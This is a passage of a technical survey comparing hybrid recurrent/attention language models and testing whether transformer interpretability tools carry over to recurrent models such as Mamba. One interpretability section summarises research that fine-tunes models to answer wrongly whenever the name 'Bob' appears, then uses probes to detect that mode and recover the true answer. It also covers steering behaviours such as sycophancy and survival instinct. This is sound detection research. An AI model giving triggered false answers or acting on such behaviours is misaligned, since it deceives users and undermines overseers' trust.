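| Mamba-3, one input and output | 10.35 | 56.4% | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3, four inputs and outputs | 10.24 | 57.6% | 36.3% | 29.3% |

All the pure recurrent models beat the transformer on perplexity and on the average, but lost badly on the last two columns. When Lahoti and colleagues added one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, the scores rose to 58.5% on SWDE and 65.9% on FDA, both higher than the transformer's. An extra normalisation layer made the hybrid much better at finding items in texts longer than those in training, but cut its FDA score to 52.4%. They predict that people will use recurrent layers mostly in hybrids.

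These are the designers' own results, and they differ from the Olmo study's on Mamba-2. Here Mamba-2 is almost level with Gated DeltaNet and slightly ahead of the transformer, whereas in the Olmo experiments it was clearly behind both at 1 billion parameters. The starting values that Bae and colleagues mention or the different training data could explain the discrepancy. Until someone tests this directly, Mamba-2's poor result in the Olmo table is weak evidence against the layer.

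In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot AI trained Kimi Linear, a hybrid that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters for each token, and compared it with a full-attention model trained by the same recipe. They report that Kimi Linear did better than the full-attention model on every task they evaluated, with short inputs, with long inputs and in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying out answers and getting rewards for good ones.

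The last of these matters because Olmo Hybrid's lead shrank in post-training, and Merrill and colleagues hadn't completed a reinforcement-learning stage. Kimi Linear suggests that hybrids can keep their advantage through reinforcement learning. But Kimi Delta Attention's designers ran this comparison, and even an identical training recipe can suit one model better than the other.

### Separate layers or parallel heads?

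Most hybrids alternate whole attention layers with whole recurrent layers. A parallel hybrid splits the heads within a layer, with half using attention and half using a recurrent update on the same input. Bae and colleagues compared the two arrangements, using about one block containing attention for every five pure Mamba-2 blocks.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Alternating hybrid | Parallel hybrid |
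|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, equal tokens | 52.0% | 52.3% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Average accuracy, equal computation | 52.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Summarising reports, after fine-tuning | 20.6 | 13.1 | 19.6 | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA questions, after fine-tuning | 51.9 | 36.5 | 51.7 | 51.0 |

The parallel hybrid did best on the language tests. Bae and colleagues developed it themselves after trying many ways of joining the two halves, so it had more tuning than the designs it beat. The last two rows are less favourable to pure recurrence than the first two. Mamba-2 had a lower loss than the transformer at equal computation, but after fine-tuning it was far worse at summarising and at one of the question-answering tests.

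Bae and colleagues also varied the share of attention in the alternating hybrid. Equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 blocks gave the lowest loss, 2.725. With a single attention block among 12 Mamba-2 blocks, the loss was 2.741, against 2.758 for pure Mamba-2, so the first attention block gave about half the total improvement. They recommend a ratio of about one to five as a compromise between quality and speed.

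The position of the attention layers also mattered. Hybrids with attention in the first block did worse than either pure design, and placing it in the middle of the network worked best. Waleffe and colleagues also started their hybrid with a Mamba-2 layer. Merrill and colleagues, however, got slightly better results from spreading attention evenly than from concentrating it in the middle. The Meta experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters, mostly trained on 60 billion tokens. NVIDIA's hybrid overtook its transformer on MMLU only late in training, so longer training could change some of these rankings.

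### Which tokens does each design predict better?

Average loss doesn't show where the gains come from. Li and Merrill gave the final 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid models the same texts and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each actual next token.

The hybrid was better on most kinds of token, and its advantage was larger on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, than on function words, such as "the" and "of". Its probability for the correct token was on average about 3.9% higher for content words and about 2.4% higher for function words. Content words are rarer and harder to predict, so Li and Merrill adjusted for frequency, difficulty, position and earlier repetition, and the advantage was still larger on content words.

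In prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX, its advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones. The advantage nearly vanished when the token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. In both cases, attention can look up the open bracket or the earlier phrase.

Li and Merrill checked these patterns with short artificial texts, placing 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word it determines. The hybrid was better at choosing "he" or "she" for a person introduced earlier and at identifying which of two things had a certain property. The transformer was better at closing a bracket at every distance. All three tasks require information from earlier in the text, so distance alone can't explain which model does better.

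Li and Merrill then compared a transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model (Gated DeltaNet), each with 1 billion parameters. The transformer and the pure recurrent model had about the same average loss late in training, but only because two differences cancelled out. On content words that didn't complete a repeated phrase, the hybrid was best, the pure recurrent model second and the transformer last. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase, the pure recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the other two, so it gave the correct token a 10–18% lower probability.

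This fits the theory well for attention, which should be good at copying and at matching brackets. It fits less well for recurrent layers, because the theorems are about tasks such as following shuffled cups. Li and Merrill suggest that a related ability helps the model keep track of the people and things in a story, but they call this explanation speculative. One result from the Olmo study counts against it. Gated DeltaNet models without negative eigenvalues are worse at the shuffling tasks, but they scored nearly the same on ordinary text as models with them. The ability that the theorems describe may therefore have little to do with what helps with nouns.

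### Pure recurrent models and hybrids

Pure recurrent models can match transformers on average, as NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model did at 8 billion parameters and several smaller models did in the other studies. But even when trained alike, they remain behind on tasks people commonly give language models, such as summarising a report, pulling a figure from a document or following the examples in a prompt. The designers of Mamba contributed to two of the studies that found this weakness, which makes the finding more credible.

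The case for hybrids is stronger, because groups using different recurrent layers, data and budgets all found that a hybrid could equal or beat a comparable transformer on most short tests. The results for Jamba, Mamba-3 and Kimi Linear come from the models' designers, NVIDIA's study shares authors with Mamba, and the best hybrid in Meta's study is a variant its own researchers designed. Olmo Hybrid is the main check on these results, and it also reports an advantage of a few points for the hybrid after pretraining. Its reasoning scores after post-training are the best reason to doubt the case for hybrids, and so far only Moonshot AI has reported a matched comparison that includes reinforcement learning.

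## Why do large models combine recurrent layers with attention?

A hybrid model can combine the steady compute per token of recurrent layers with attention's exact lookup because its layers share the residual stream. If an attention layer finds a file name 300,000 tokens back, it adds the name to the current token's vector, and every later layer can use it, including recurrent layers whose states no longer hold it. Recurrent layers also help attention. For example, they can mark each line of code with the function it belongs to, and a later attention layer can search for that mark directly.

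In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA says its hybrids use Mamba-2 layers to process the sequence with fixed computation and memory per token, and a few attention layers to move information accurately between any two positions. Raschka points out that this design is still limited because the recurrent layers between the attention layers work from a compressed state.

### Common layouts

Most large hybrids repeat a short pattern of layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 12 groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Ling 2.5, with roughly a trillion parameters, has seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, for each attention layer. The table leaves out the feed-forward layers.

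| Model | Parameters | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 full |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 full |
| Qwen3.5, 397B version | 397 billion | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse |

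Some designs are less regular. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Nemotron-H, where the spacing of the attention layers varies, and Zamba2, which reuses the same attention weights at several depths. Reusing weights reduces the parameter count but not the cache size, because each depth has its own keys and values.

Falcon-H1 instead has attention heads and Mamba-2 heads side by side in the same layer. A parallel design did best on the language tests in Meta's comparison, but it needs a cache in every layer because every layer contains some attention. In a 32-layer transformer, replacing half of each layer's attention heads with recurrent ones halves the cache, whereas alternating three recurrent layers with one attention layer cuts it to a quarter.

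### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the largest test of the hybrid design so far. Moonshot AI released its weights on July 27, 2026. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes it as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token. In nearly every feed-forward layer, each token goes through 16 of 896 small networks, called experts, plus two that every token uses.

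K3's 93 layers form 23 groups of three Kimi Delta Attention layers and one attention layer, with one more attention layer at the end. The attention layers read the whole text, up to 1,048,576 tokens, but store it in compressed form. With K3's 96 heads, ordinary attention would cache a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each head, or 24,576 numbers per token in each layer. K3 instead uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which caches one much shorter vector and reconstructs the keys and values from it. According to SGLang, that vector takes up about 1.125 KB, enough for 576 16-bit numbers.

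Compression therefore reduces K3's cache about 43-fold, and replacing 69 of the 93 attention layers with recurrent layers reduces it by a further factor of 3.9. The cache is small mainly because of compression, although the fourfold saving from recurrent layers still matters at a million tokens.

K3's 69 recurrent layers have 96 heads each, with a 128 × 128 state per head, so together they store about 109 million numbers regardless of the text's length. At a million tokens, its 24 attention layers store about 14.5 billion. The attention cache therefore holds more than 99% of the numbers that K3 stores about a full-length text, even though three quarters of the layers that mix tokens are recurrent.

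K3's recurrent layers also supply word order. Most transformers encode position by rotating queries and keys, but K3 has no position encoding. As SGLang explains, an earlier token passes through more decay steps and corrections on its way to the current state, so the recurrent layers' output already depends on order and distance. The attention layers receive that output through the residual stream. Because K3 doesn't rotate queries and keys, a very long text can't produce unfamiliar rotation angles. Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omits position encoding from every layer.

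Moonshot AI also changed Kimi Delta Attention slightly for K3. The training program divides keys by their accumulated decay, which can produce extreme numbers, so K3 keeps every decay factor above e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. This limit lets the program do all the work within a chunk as fast matrix multiplications. A head can't fully clear a coordinate in one token, but two tokens in a row can reduce it to less than 0.005% of its original value.

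K3 also changes how layers combine their outputs. An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to one running sum. K3 divides its layers into eight blocks and keeps a separate sum for each. Every layer takes as input a weighted mix of the token's embedding, the earlier blocks' sums and the current block's sum so far. Moonshot AI calls this mechanism Attention Residuals. It lets a deep layer give more weight to an early block whose contribution would otherwise be obscured by later layers' outputs. The mechanism is unrelated to recurrence over tokens, but anyone comparing K3's internals with an ordinary transformer's has to account for it.

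K3's one-trillion-parameter predecessor used softmax attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), so Moonshot AI moved its main line of models to the hybrid design deliberately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, but that figure combines the effects of the new layers, the experts and the training data. In the tests reported in the same post, K3 ranked behind the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the other models. These results are good evidence that a hybrid can work at this size, but we don't know how a full-attention K3 would have done, because nobody has trained one.

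Developers elsewhere have since tested K3's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports replacing Gated DeltaNet with it in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.02, mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the score on MMLU-Pro with written reasoning rose by 5 points.

### Making the attention layers sparse

Moonshot AI kept all 69 recurrent layers in K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, and changed the other 24 layers. According to Raschka, those 24 use DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. The cache stays as large as before.

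Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the company switched the attention layers to sparse attention without pretraining a new model. The score on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The switch clearly didn't ruin the model, but K3.1 Pro also received far more reinforcement learning than K3, which could hide a moderate loss from sparse attention.

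Other developers had already combined recurrent layers with sparse attention. In *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, Li Na (2026) describes a 2026 trend of replacing full attention with sparse attention in hybrids. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August, keeps Qwen's pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer but makes the attention sparse. Its scoring network selects whole blocks of tokens, as *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) explains.

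GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 34 recurrent layers, called Kimi Delta Attention, and 11 sparse attention layers. The recurrent layer comes from Moonshot AI and the sparse attention from DeepSeek. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls the model a "super hybrid" because neither kind of layer reads the full text. Like K3, the model has no position encoding in its attention layers, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*.

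Attention layers in these models don't guarantee exact lookup, because the scoring network has to pick the right tokens first. If it misses one, the current step goes ahead without it. The model can still find that token at a later step, which a purely recurrent model can't do once its state has lost the item.

### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA has stayed with Mamba-2, the simpler recurrent layer, and uses fewer attention layers than Qwen or Moonshot AI. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design of Nemotron 3 Super to 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active per token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents two smaller models that followed in October 2026. Both start from earlier Nemotron 3 weights and learn from the next-larger model in the family.

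A hybrid can lose its ability to use very long inputs during later training, as Nemotron 3.5 Super did. NVIDIA first extended the model's context to a million tokens, then trained it on 65 billion tokens of software-engineering data in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The model then scored only 33.5 on the million-token version of RULER. Training on another 9 billion tokens brought the score back to 81.0.

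Buitrago Ruiz and Gu saw something similar in much smaller, purely recurrent models, which could lose their ability to handle long texts if training on short ones continued. But in Nemotron, either the recurrent layers or the attention layers could have caused the drop. The quick recovery suggests that the model still had the capacity to handle long texts and that training on shorter ones had changed how it used that capacity.

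### MiniMax's return to full attention

The best-known evidence against hybrids comes from MiniMax, a Chinese company that adopted the design early and then dropped it. According to Li Na, MiniMax first trained a purely linear-attention model with about 15 billion parameters, which came close to a transformer. Larger versions had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts, so the developers put some full attention back. After about 3,700 pretraining experiments, they settled on seven Lightning Attention layers for each full attention layer. They used this layout in MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter model released in January 2025.

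In October 2025 the company released M2 with full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the earlier hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and LongBench. At a larger scale, Sun says, they had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several facts or intermediate conclusions.

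MiniMax then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the developers didn't know whether this result would hold for even larger models, or what other weaknesses they had yet to find. Checking would have taken a great deal of computation, and the hybrid was meant to save computation.

Sun also objected that the software was immature. Linear attention should in theory take less compute than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax still needed ways to store states in low precision, reuse computation from the beginnings of texts and run speculative decoding. Sun expected all three problems to be solvable, and methods such as ReplaySSM have since made progress on them. MiniMax had also had serious precision problems when training its previous model, M1, with reinforcement learning.

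Later evidence supports the argument about hidden weaknesses more than the one about software. Standard tests can miss an important loss, and Olmo Hybrid lost its lead in competition mathematics after post-training despite good scores elsewhere. But Sun gives no scores for the reasoning deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size. MiniMax's hybrids also used a recurrent layer without the delta rule and had only one attention layer in eight. K3 has better recurrent layers and twice the proportion of attention layers, so MiniMax's result may not apply to it.

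Sun wrote in the post that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow as texts got longer. Some readers nevertheless took the post to mean that efficient attention had failed altogether. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected that MiniMax hadn't said so. He had a stake in the question because his team was building hybrids, but Sun's post supports his objection.

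### Sparse attention without recurrent layers

MiniMax moved away from full attention again with M3 in June 2026, choosing sparse attention and no recurrent layers. Li Na attributes the change to AI agents, whose histories of searches, code and error messages keep growing as they work. MiniMax reports that with a million tokens of context, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token.

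DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5 also rely on sparse attention alone. This avoids the problems that a compressed state causes with reused prefixes and rejected draft tokens, but the full cache stays in memory. A company that mostly wants to reduce computation can therefore reasonably skip recurrent layers, which are more useful when memory for many long conversations is the bottleneck. Z.ai has tried both approaches within the same model series, which suggests that its developers don't consider the matter settled.

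All these examples are open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the layer layouts of their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether those are hybrids. The spread of hybrids among open models is only weak evidence about these flagship models, because the companies differ in how much computation they have and how they serve users.

### Converting a trained transformer

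Developers who already have a good transformer can replace some of its layers instead of training a hybrid from scratch. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' *Priming* stayed close to the original transformer, but it kept half the attention layers, so its cache shrinks only by half. A hybrid with one attention layer in four shrinks the cache by about three quarters.

MiniMax had less success with a different conversion. It took a model trained with full attention and continued training with sliding-window attention in part of the network, mixing the two types both across layers and within a layer. Performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. Sun attributes this to certain attention heads that learn early in pretraining to retrieve distant items or continue repeated patterns, and that hardly change in later training. Developers could keep full attention in those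 heads, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all.

This result concerns sliding windows, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues found work less well than recurrent layers in converted hybrids. Even so, Sun's explanation is a reason to choose carefully which attention layers to replace, since a few of them may do most of the long-distance lookup.

Researchers at Apple removed attention completely by distilling a transformer into a Mamba model, which means they trained the Mamba model (the student) to imitate the transformer (the teacher). In distillation, the student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the actual next token alone. The student reached a perplexity of 14.11, compared with the teacher's 13.86, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 2% lower on average.

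Perplexity is a poor measure of what a recurrent model loses when it is distilled from a transformer, because pure recurrent models can predict ordinary text well and still fail to retrieve specific details from earlier in it. Distillation can help the model use its state better, but the state's fixed size still limits how much the model can copy.

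## Do interpretability methods built for transformers still work?

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its output. They developed most of their tools on transformers. Some depend on attention, but others need only the residual stream, which most recurrent models also have.

| Tool | What researchers do with it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal vectors | Residual stream |
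| Steering vector | Add a fixed vector to the internal vectors to make a behaviour more or less likely | Residual stream |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Convert the vector at a middle layer into next-token probabilities, either directly or after a learned linear correction | Residual stream |
| Sparse autoencoder | Train a second network to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary | Residual stream |
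| Activation patching | Copy internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the answer changes | Any internal values |
| Rank-one model editing | Change one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a fact | A matrix that helps to recall facts |
| Attention maps | Read how much weight each token gives to each earlier token | Attention weights |
| Attention knock-out | Set the weight between two chosen tokens to zero and measure the effect | Attention weights |

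Residual-stream tools should work on recurrent models with little change, and so should activation patching, which works on any network. Rank-one editing is less certain to work, because researchers use it to edit facts in a transformer's feed-forward networks, and Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks. Attention maps and attention knock-out have no direct equivalent in a recurrent layer.

### Probes, steering vectors and lenses

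Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested residual-stream tools on Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2 7B.

The test used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. To get a steering vector, the researchers averaged the residual-stream vectors at the answer letter for answers that showed the behaviour, then subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They multiplied the result by a number between −3 and 3 and added it while the model answered.

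Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently. Each result comes from the layer where steering had the largest effect.

A recurrent model can also be steered through its state. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and after "Write in English". They added half of this vector to the state once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token. Combining the two methods worked slightly better than using either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because ordinary steering already changes the state.

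The tuned lens also worked on Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. Its predictions improved with each deeper layer, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, however, the lens returns the current token instead of a guess at the next one. This happens because the released Mamba models use the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce predictions, not because they are recurrent.

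The third test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice", then checked whether the probes could still identify the right answer to hard questions with "Bob". The table gives average scores over 11 tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

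| Test | Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one | Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one | Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Detect that the model is in its "Bob" mode | Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Detect that the model is in its "Bob" mode | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |

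The probes worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer and failed on the same tasks. In both models, difference-in-means probes were nearly perfect at judging a text's sentiment but close to chance on modular arithmetic and squaring. The set-up is artificial, since a single word triggers the wrong answers. The results show that the probes transfer to Mamba, but not that they would catch a model whose false answers had a less obvious trigger.

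### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to find out where Mamba recalls facts. They compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, using three runs for each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball".
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers replace Jordan with Pelé, and the model answers "soccer".
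3. In the patched run, they keep Pelé in the prompt but replace one internal vector with the corresponding vector from the Jordan run.

They measured how much of the original answer's probability p the patch restored:

effect = (p in patched run − p in corrupted run) / (p in clean run − p in corrupted run)

If "basketball" had a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect would be 0.5.

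Across 400 facts, vectors had a large effect at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Transformers show the same pattern, but the shift from one place to the other was even sharper in Mamba, at around layer 46 of 64.

The main difference was that Mamba had no component that specialised in the subject, whereas a transformer's feed-forward networks matter mostly there. This may be because Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks. Most later hybrids have them, so they may look more like transformers in this respect. The output of Mamba's state-space part mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, as attention does in a transformer.

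Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with rank-one model editing, which treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To make the model name England instead of France as the country Emmanuel Macron leads, the method finds the key that represents Macron, computes a value that would produce the new answer, and changes the matrix so that the key returns that value. A delta-rule layer updates its state in a similar way as it processes text, but this edit permanently changes the trained weights.

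The researchers tried 2,000 edits at every layer and with three different matrices. They checked whether each edit worked, held when they reworded the question, and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. Edits to any of the three matrices scored well across a range of early and middle layers. Editing the matrix that produces the block's final output worked best, although the patching results could have suggested the gate matrix. At some middle layers, edits to the gate matrix suddenly became much less effective. Patching is therefore only a rough guide to where an edit will work, as earlier research also found in transformers.

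They also tested whether one linear function could replace the model's computation for a whole type of fact. A function estimated from five examples gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 types of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

### Circuits, and names that arrive one position late

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a well-known example in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model. The prompt introduces three people, say Ann, Ben and Cara, and then says that Cara and Ann gave a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Ben", and does so about 96% of the time.

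Layer 39 of 48 was the most important. The researchers showed this by blocking every layer from passing task-related information between tokens, then unblocking one layer at a time until accuracy was back to about 90%. They repeated this for different prompts and name changes, and every resulting set of unblocked layers included 39 and 15. Layer 0 mattered in other tests, but it was in only 18% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

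Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the model's answer through layer 39. They averaged the vectors that the layer's state-space part receives for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This changed the model's preferred answer to the added name more than 95% of the time. The vectors for the first three names in the prompt were interchangeable, but they didn't work well in place of the repeated names in the second sentence, so the model's vectors distinguish a repeated name from a new one. The researchers don't know how the earlier layers make this distinction, so they have explained only part of the circuit.

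The swap worked only when it changed the vector one token after each name. In layer 39, the short convolution before the state update moves the names forward by one position, so the layer writes "Ann" to the state when it reads the comma after "Ann".

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same delay in another model and task. They studied induction, a form of associative recall. For example, after reading "Tim Rice wrote", a model predicts "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first adds information about "Tim" to the vector for "Rice". When "Tim" reappears, the second uses that information to find "Rice" and copy it.

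In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, most of this happens in layer 17. The convolution combines "Tim" and "Rice" at the position of the next token, "wrote", where the layer stores the pair in its state. At the second "Tim", the layer retrieves "Rice" from the state. Wang and colleagues consider this the same algorithm as in transformers, with a convolution in place of the first head.

Neither group knows why the delay occurs. The convolution's window covers both words, so it could already combine them at "Rice". A researcher who changes what the layer writes at "Rice" might see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't use the word. Most later recurrent layers also have a short convolution, so researchers could make the same mistake with them. However, both studies tested only small Mamba models.

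### Do the two designs learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues also compared the features that Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M learn. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models, each with a dictionary of 24,576 features. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

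The best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features averaged 0.74. The same comparison gave 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different random starts, and 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore made hardly more difference than retraining the same one. Individual neurons showed almost no match between Mamba and Pythia. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

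The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates to match as in the comparison between two Pythia models. The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more abstract themes, which would probably include something like deception, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. But abstract features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture isn't the main reason for their weaker matches.

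### Hidden attention

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives an equivalent of attention weights for Mamba by writing the layer as a triangular matrix. Dao and Gu later wrote the Mamba-2 layer as a triangular matrix too.

The difficulty is the number of these matrices. An attention layer has one for each head, usually a few dozen. Mamba has one for each entry in the state, because each entry has its own decay rate. A layer with 2,048 channels and 16 state entries per channel therefore has 32,768. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has roughly 100N times as many matrices as an attention layer, where N is the number of entries per channel.

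There are too many matrices to inspect individually, so researchers add up the N matrices of each channel and average the results over the channels. This average can be misleading because the weights can be negative. If a token has a weight of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another, the two average to zero even though the token affects both channels. Transformer attention weights can't cancel this way because the softmax makes them positive.

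Ali and colleagues tested their method mainly on image models, using the combined weights to mark the object in a photograph. With the raw weights, they classified 68% of pixels correctly for Mamba and 60% for a transformer. With a method that also uses gradients, they classified 75% correctly for Mamba and 79% for the transformer. They caution that these scores show only that Mamba's weights are about as useful as the transformer's, not which model is easier to explain.

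Later designs have far fewer matrices. Mamba-2 uses the same decay factor for all channels in a head, so those channels share one matrix. Gated DeltaNet also has one matrix per head. Researchers can therefore study these layers one head at a time, as they do with attention.

### Why is it hard to tell which token caused what?

In an attention layer, each earlier token has its own entry in the KV cache, so a researcher can delete one entry and leave the rest unchanged. A recurrent layer adds all the tokens into the same set of numbers, called the state. A 7 in the state could be the sum of 5 and 2 or of 3 and 4, and the state alone doesn't show which. Researchers can rerun the text and record what each token adds, but even a complete record doesn't show what caused the output.

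One reason is that a token can also erase information already in the state. Suppose the state is a single number, an early token sets it to 1, and the next token multiplies it by 0.1 and adds nothing. The final value is 0.1, and the hidden attention matrix attributes all of it to the early token. Yet the next token had the larger effect, because without it the value would still be 1.

In a delta-rule layer, a single token can add information and erase it at the same time. In an earlier example, the layer stored 5 under one key and then 7 under an overlapping key, and reading with the first key returned 7.4. Of this, 3.2 comes from the first token and 4.2 from the second. But the second token also erased 1.8 of the original 5, so its net effect was 2.4. Either 4.2 or 2.4 is a reasonable measure of the second token's influence, depending on whether the measure should account for what the token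 erased.

Softmax attention has a related problem, because a token with a high score reduces the weight on the others. This affects only the current output, while an erasure in a recurrent state affects every later token.

The convolution causes a further problem. It mixes neighbouring tokens and then applies a nonlinear function before the state update, so what the layer writes at one position depends on several tokens, and researchers can't separate their contributions exactly.

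For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues could only partly adapt attention knock-out to Mamba. They couldn't cut the connection between two chosen tokens, so they replaced a token's input to the convolution and the state with an average value across ten neighbouring layers at a time. This stops the token from influencing any later token through those layers. Their experiment used 700 facts.

Blocking the tokens that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject had a strong effect in the earliest layers, where the model combines the parts of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes information about the subject to later tokens. Other researchers found a similar pattern in transformers. But the method also changes every token between the blocked one and the end of the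 prompt, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't confirm that the last token plays the same special role in Mamba.

### MambaLRP

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a model's output back to its input tokens, to Mamba models. The method starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. A rule called conservation requires the total to stay the same at every step, so if the output score is 10, the relevance scores of all the input tokens should add up to 10.

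The simplest version multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In Mamba, this violates conservation in three places, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues corrected each one:

- **The activation function.** Mamba uses x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped function. The correction treats σ(x) as a constant.
- **The state update.** The decay factor and the input and output maps depend on the token. The correction computes them as usual, then treats them as constants.
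- **The output gate.** The block multiplies two values that both depend on the same input, which counts the relevance twice. For example, if y = x·x and x = 3, then y is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18. The correction treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the total back to 9.

With these changes, the relevance scores nearly added up to the output. To test whether they also identified the right tokens, the researchers removed tokens from the input in order of relevance and recorded the score of the model's predicted answer. The answer's score should change little when the least relevant tokens are removed first and fall quickly when the most relevant are removed first. The table shows the difference between the results of the two removal orders (higher is better) for the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, on the sentiment of film reviews and on occupations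 in medical biographies.

| Method | Film reviews | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 |
| Integrated gradients, a method for any network | 0.32 | 1.94 |
| Hidden attention, combined across layers | 0.45 | 2.24 |
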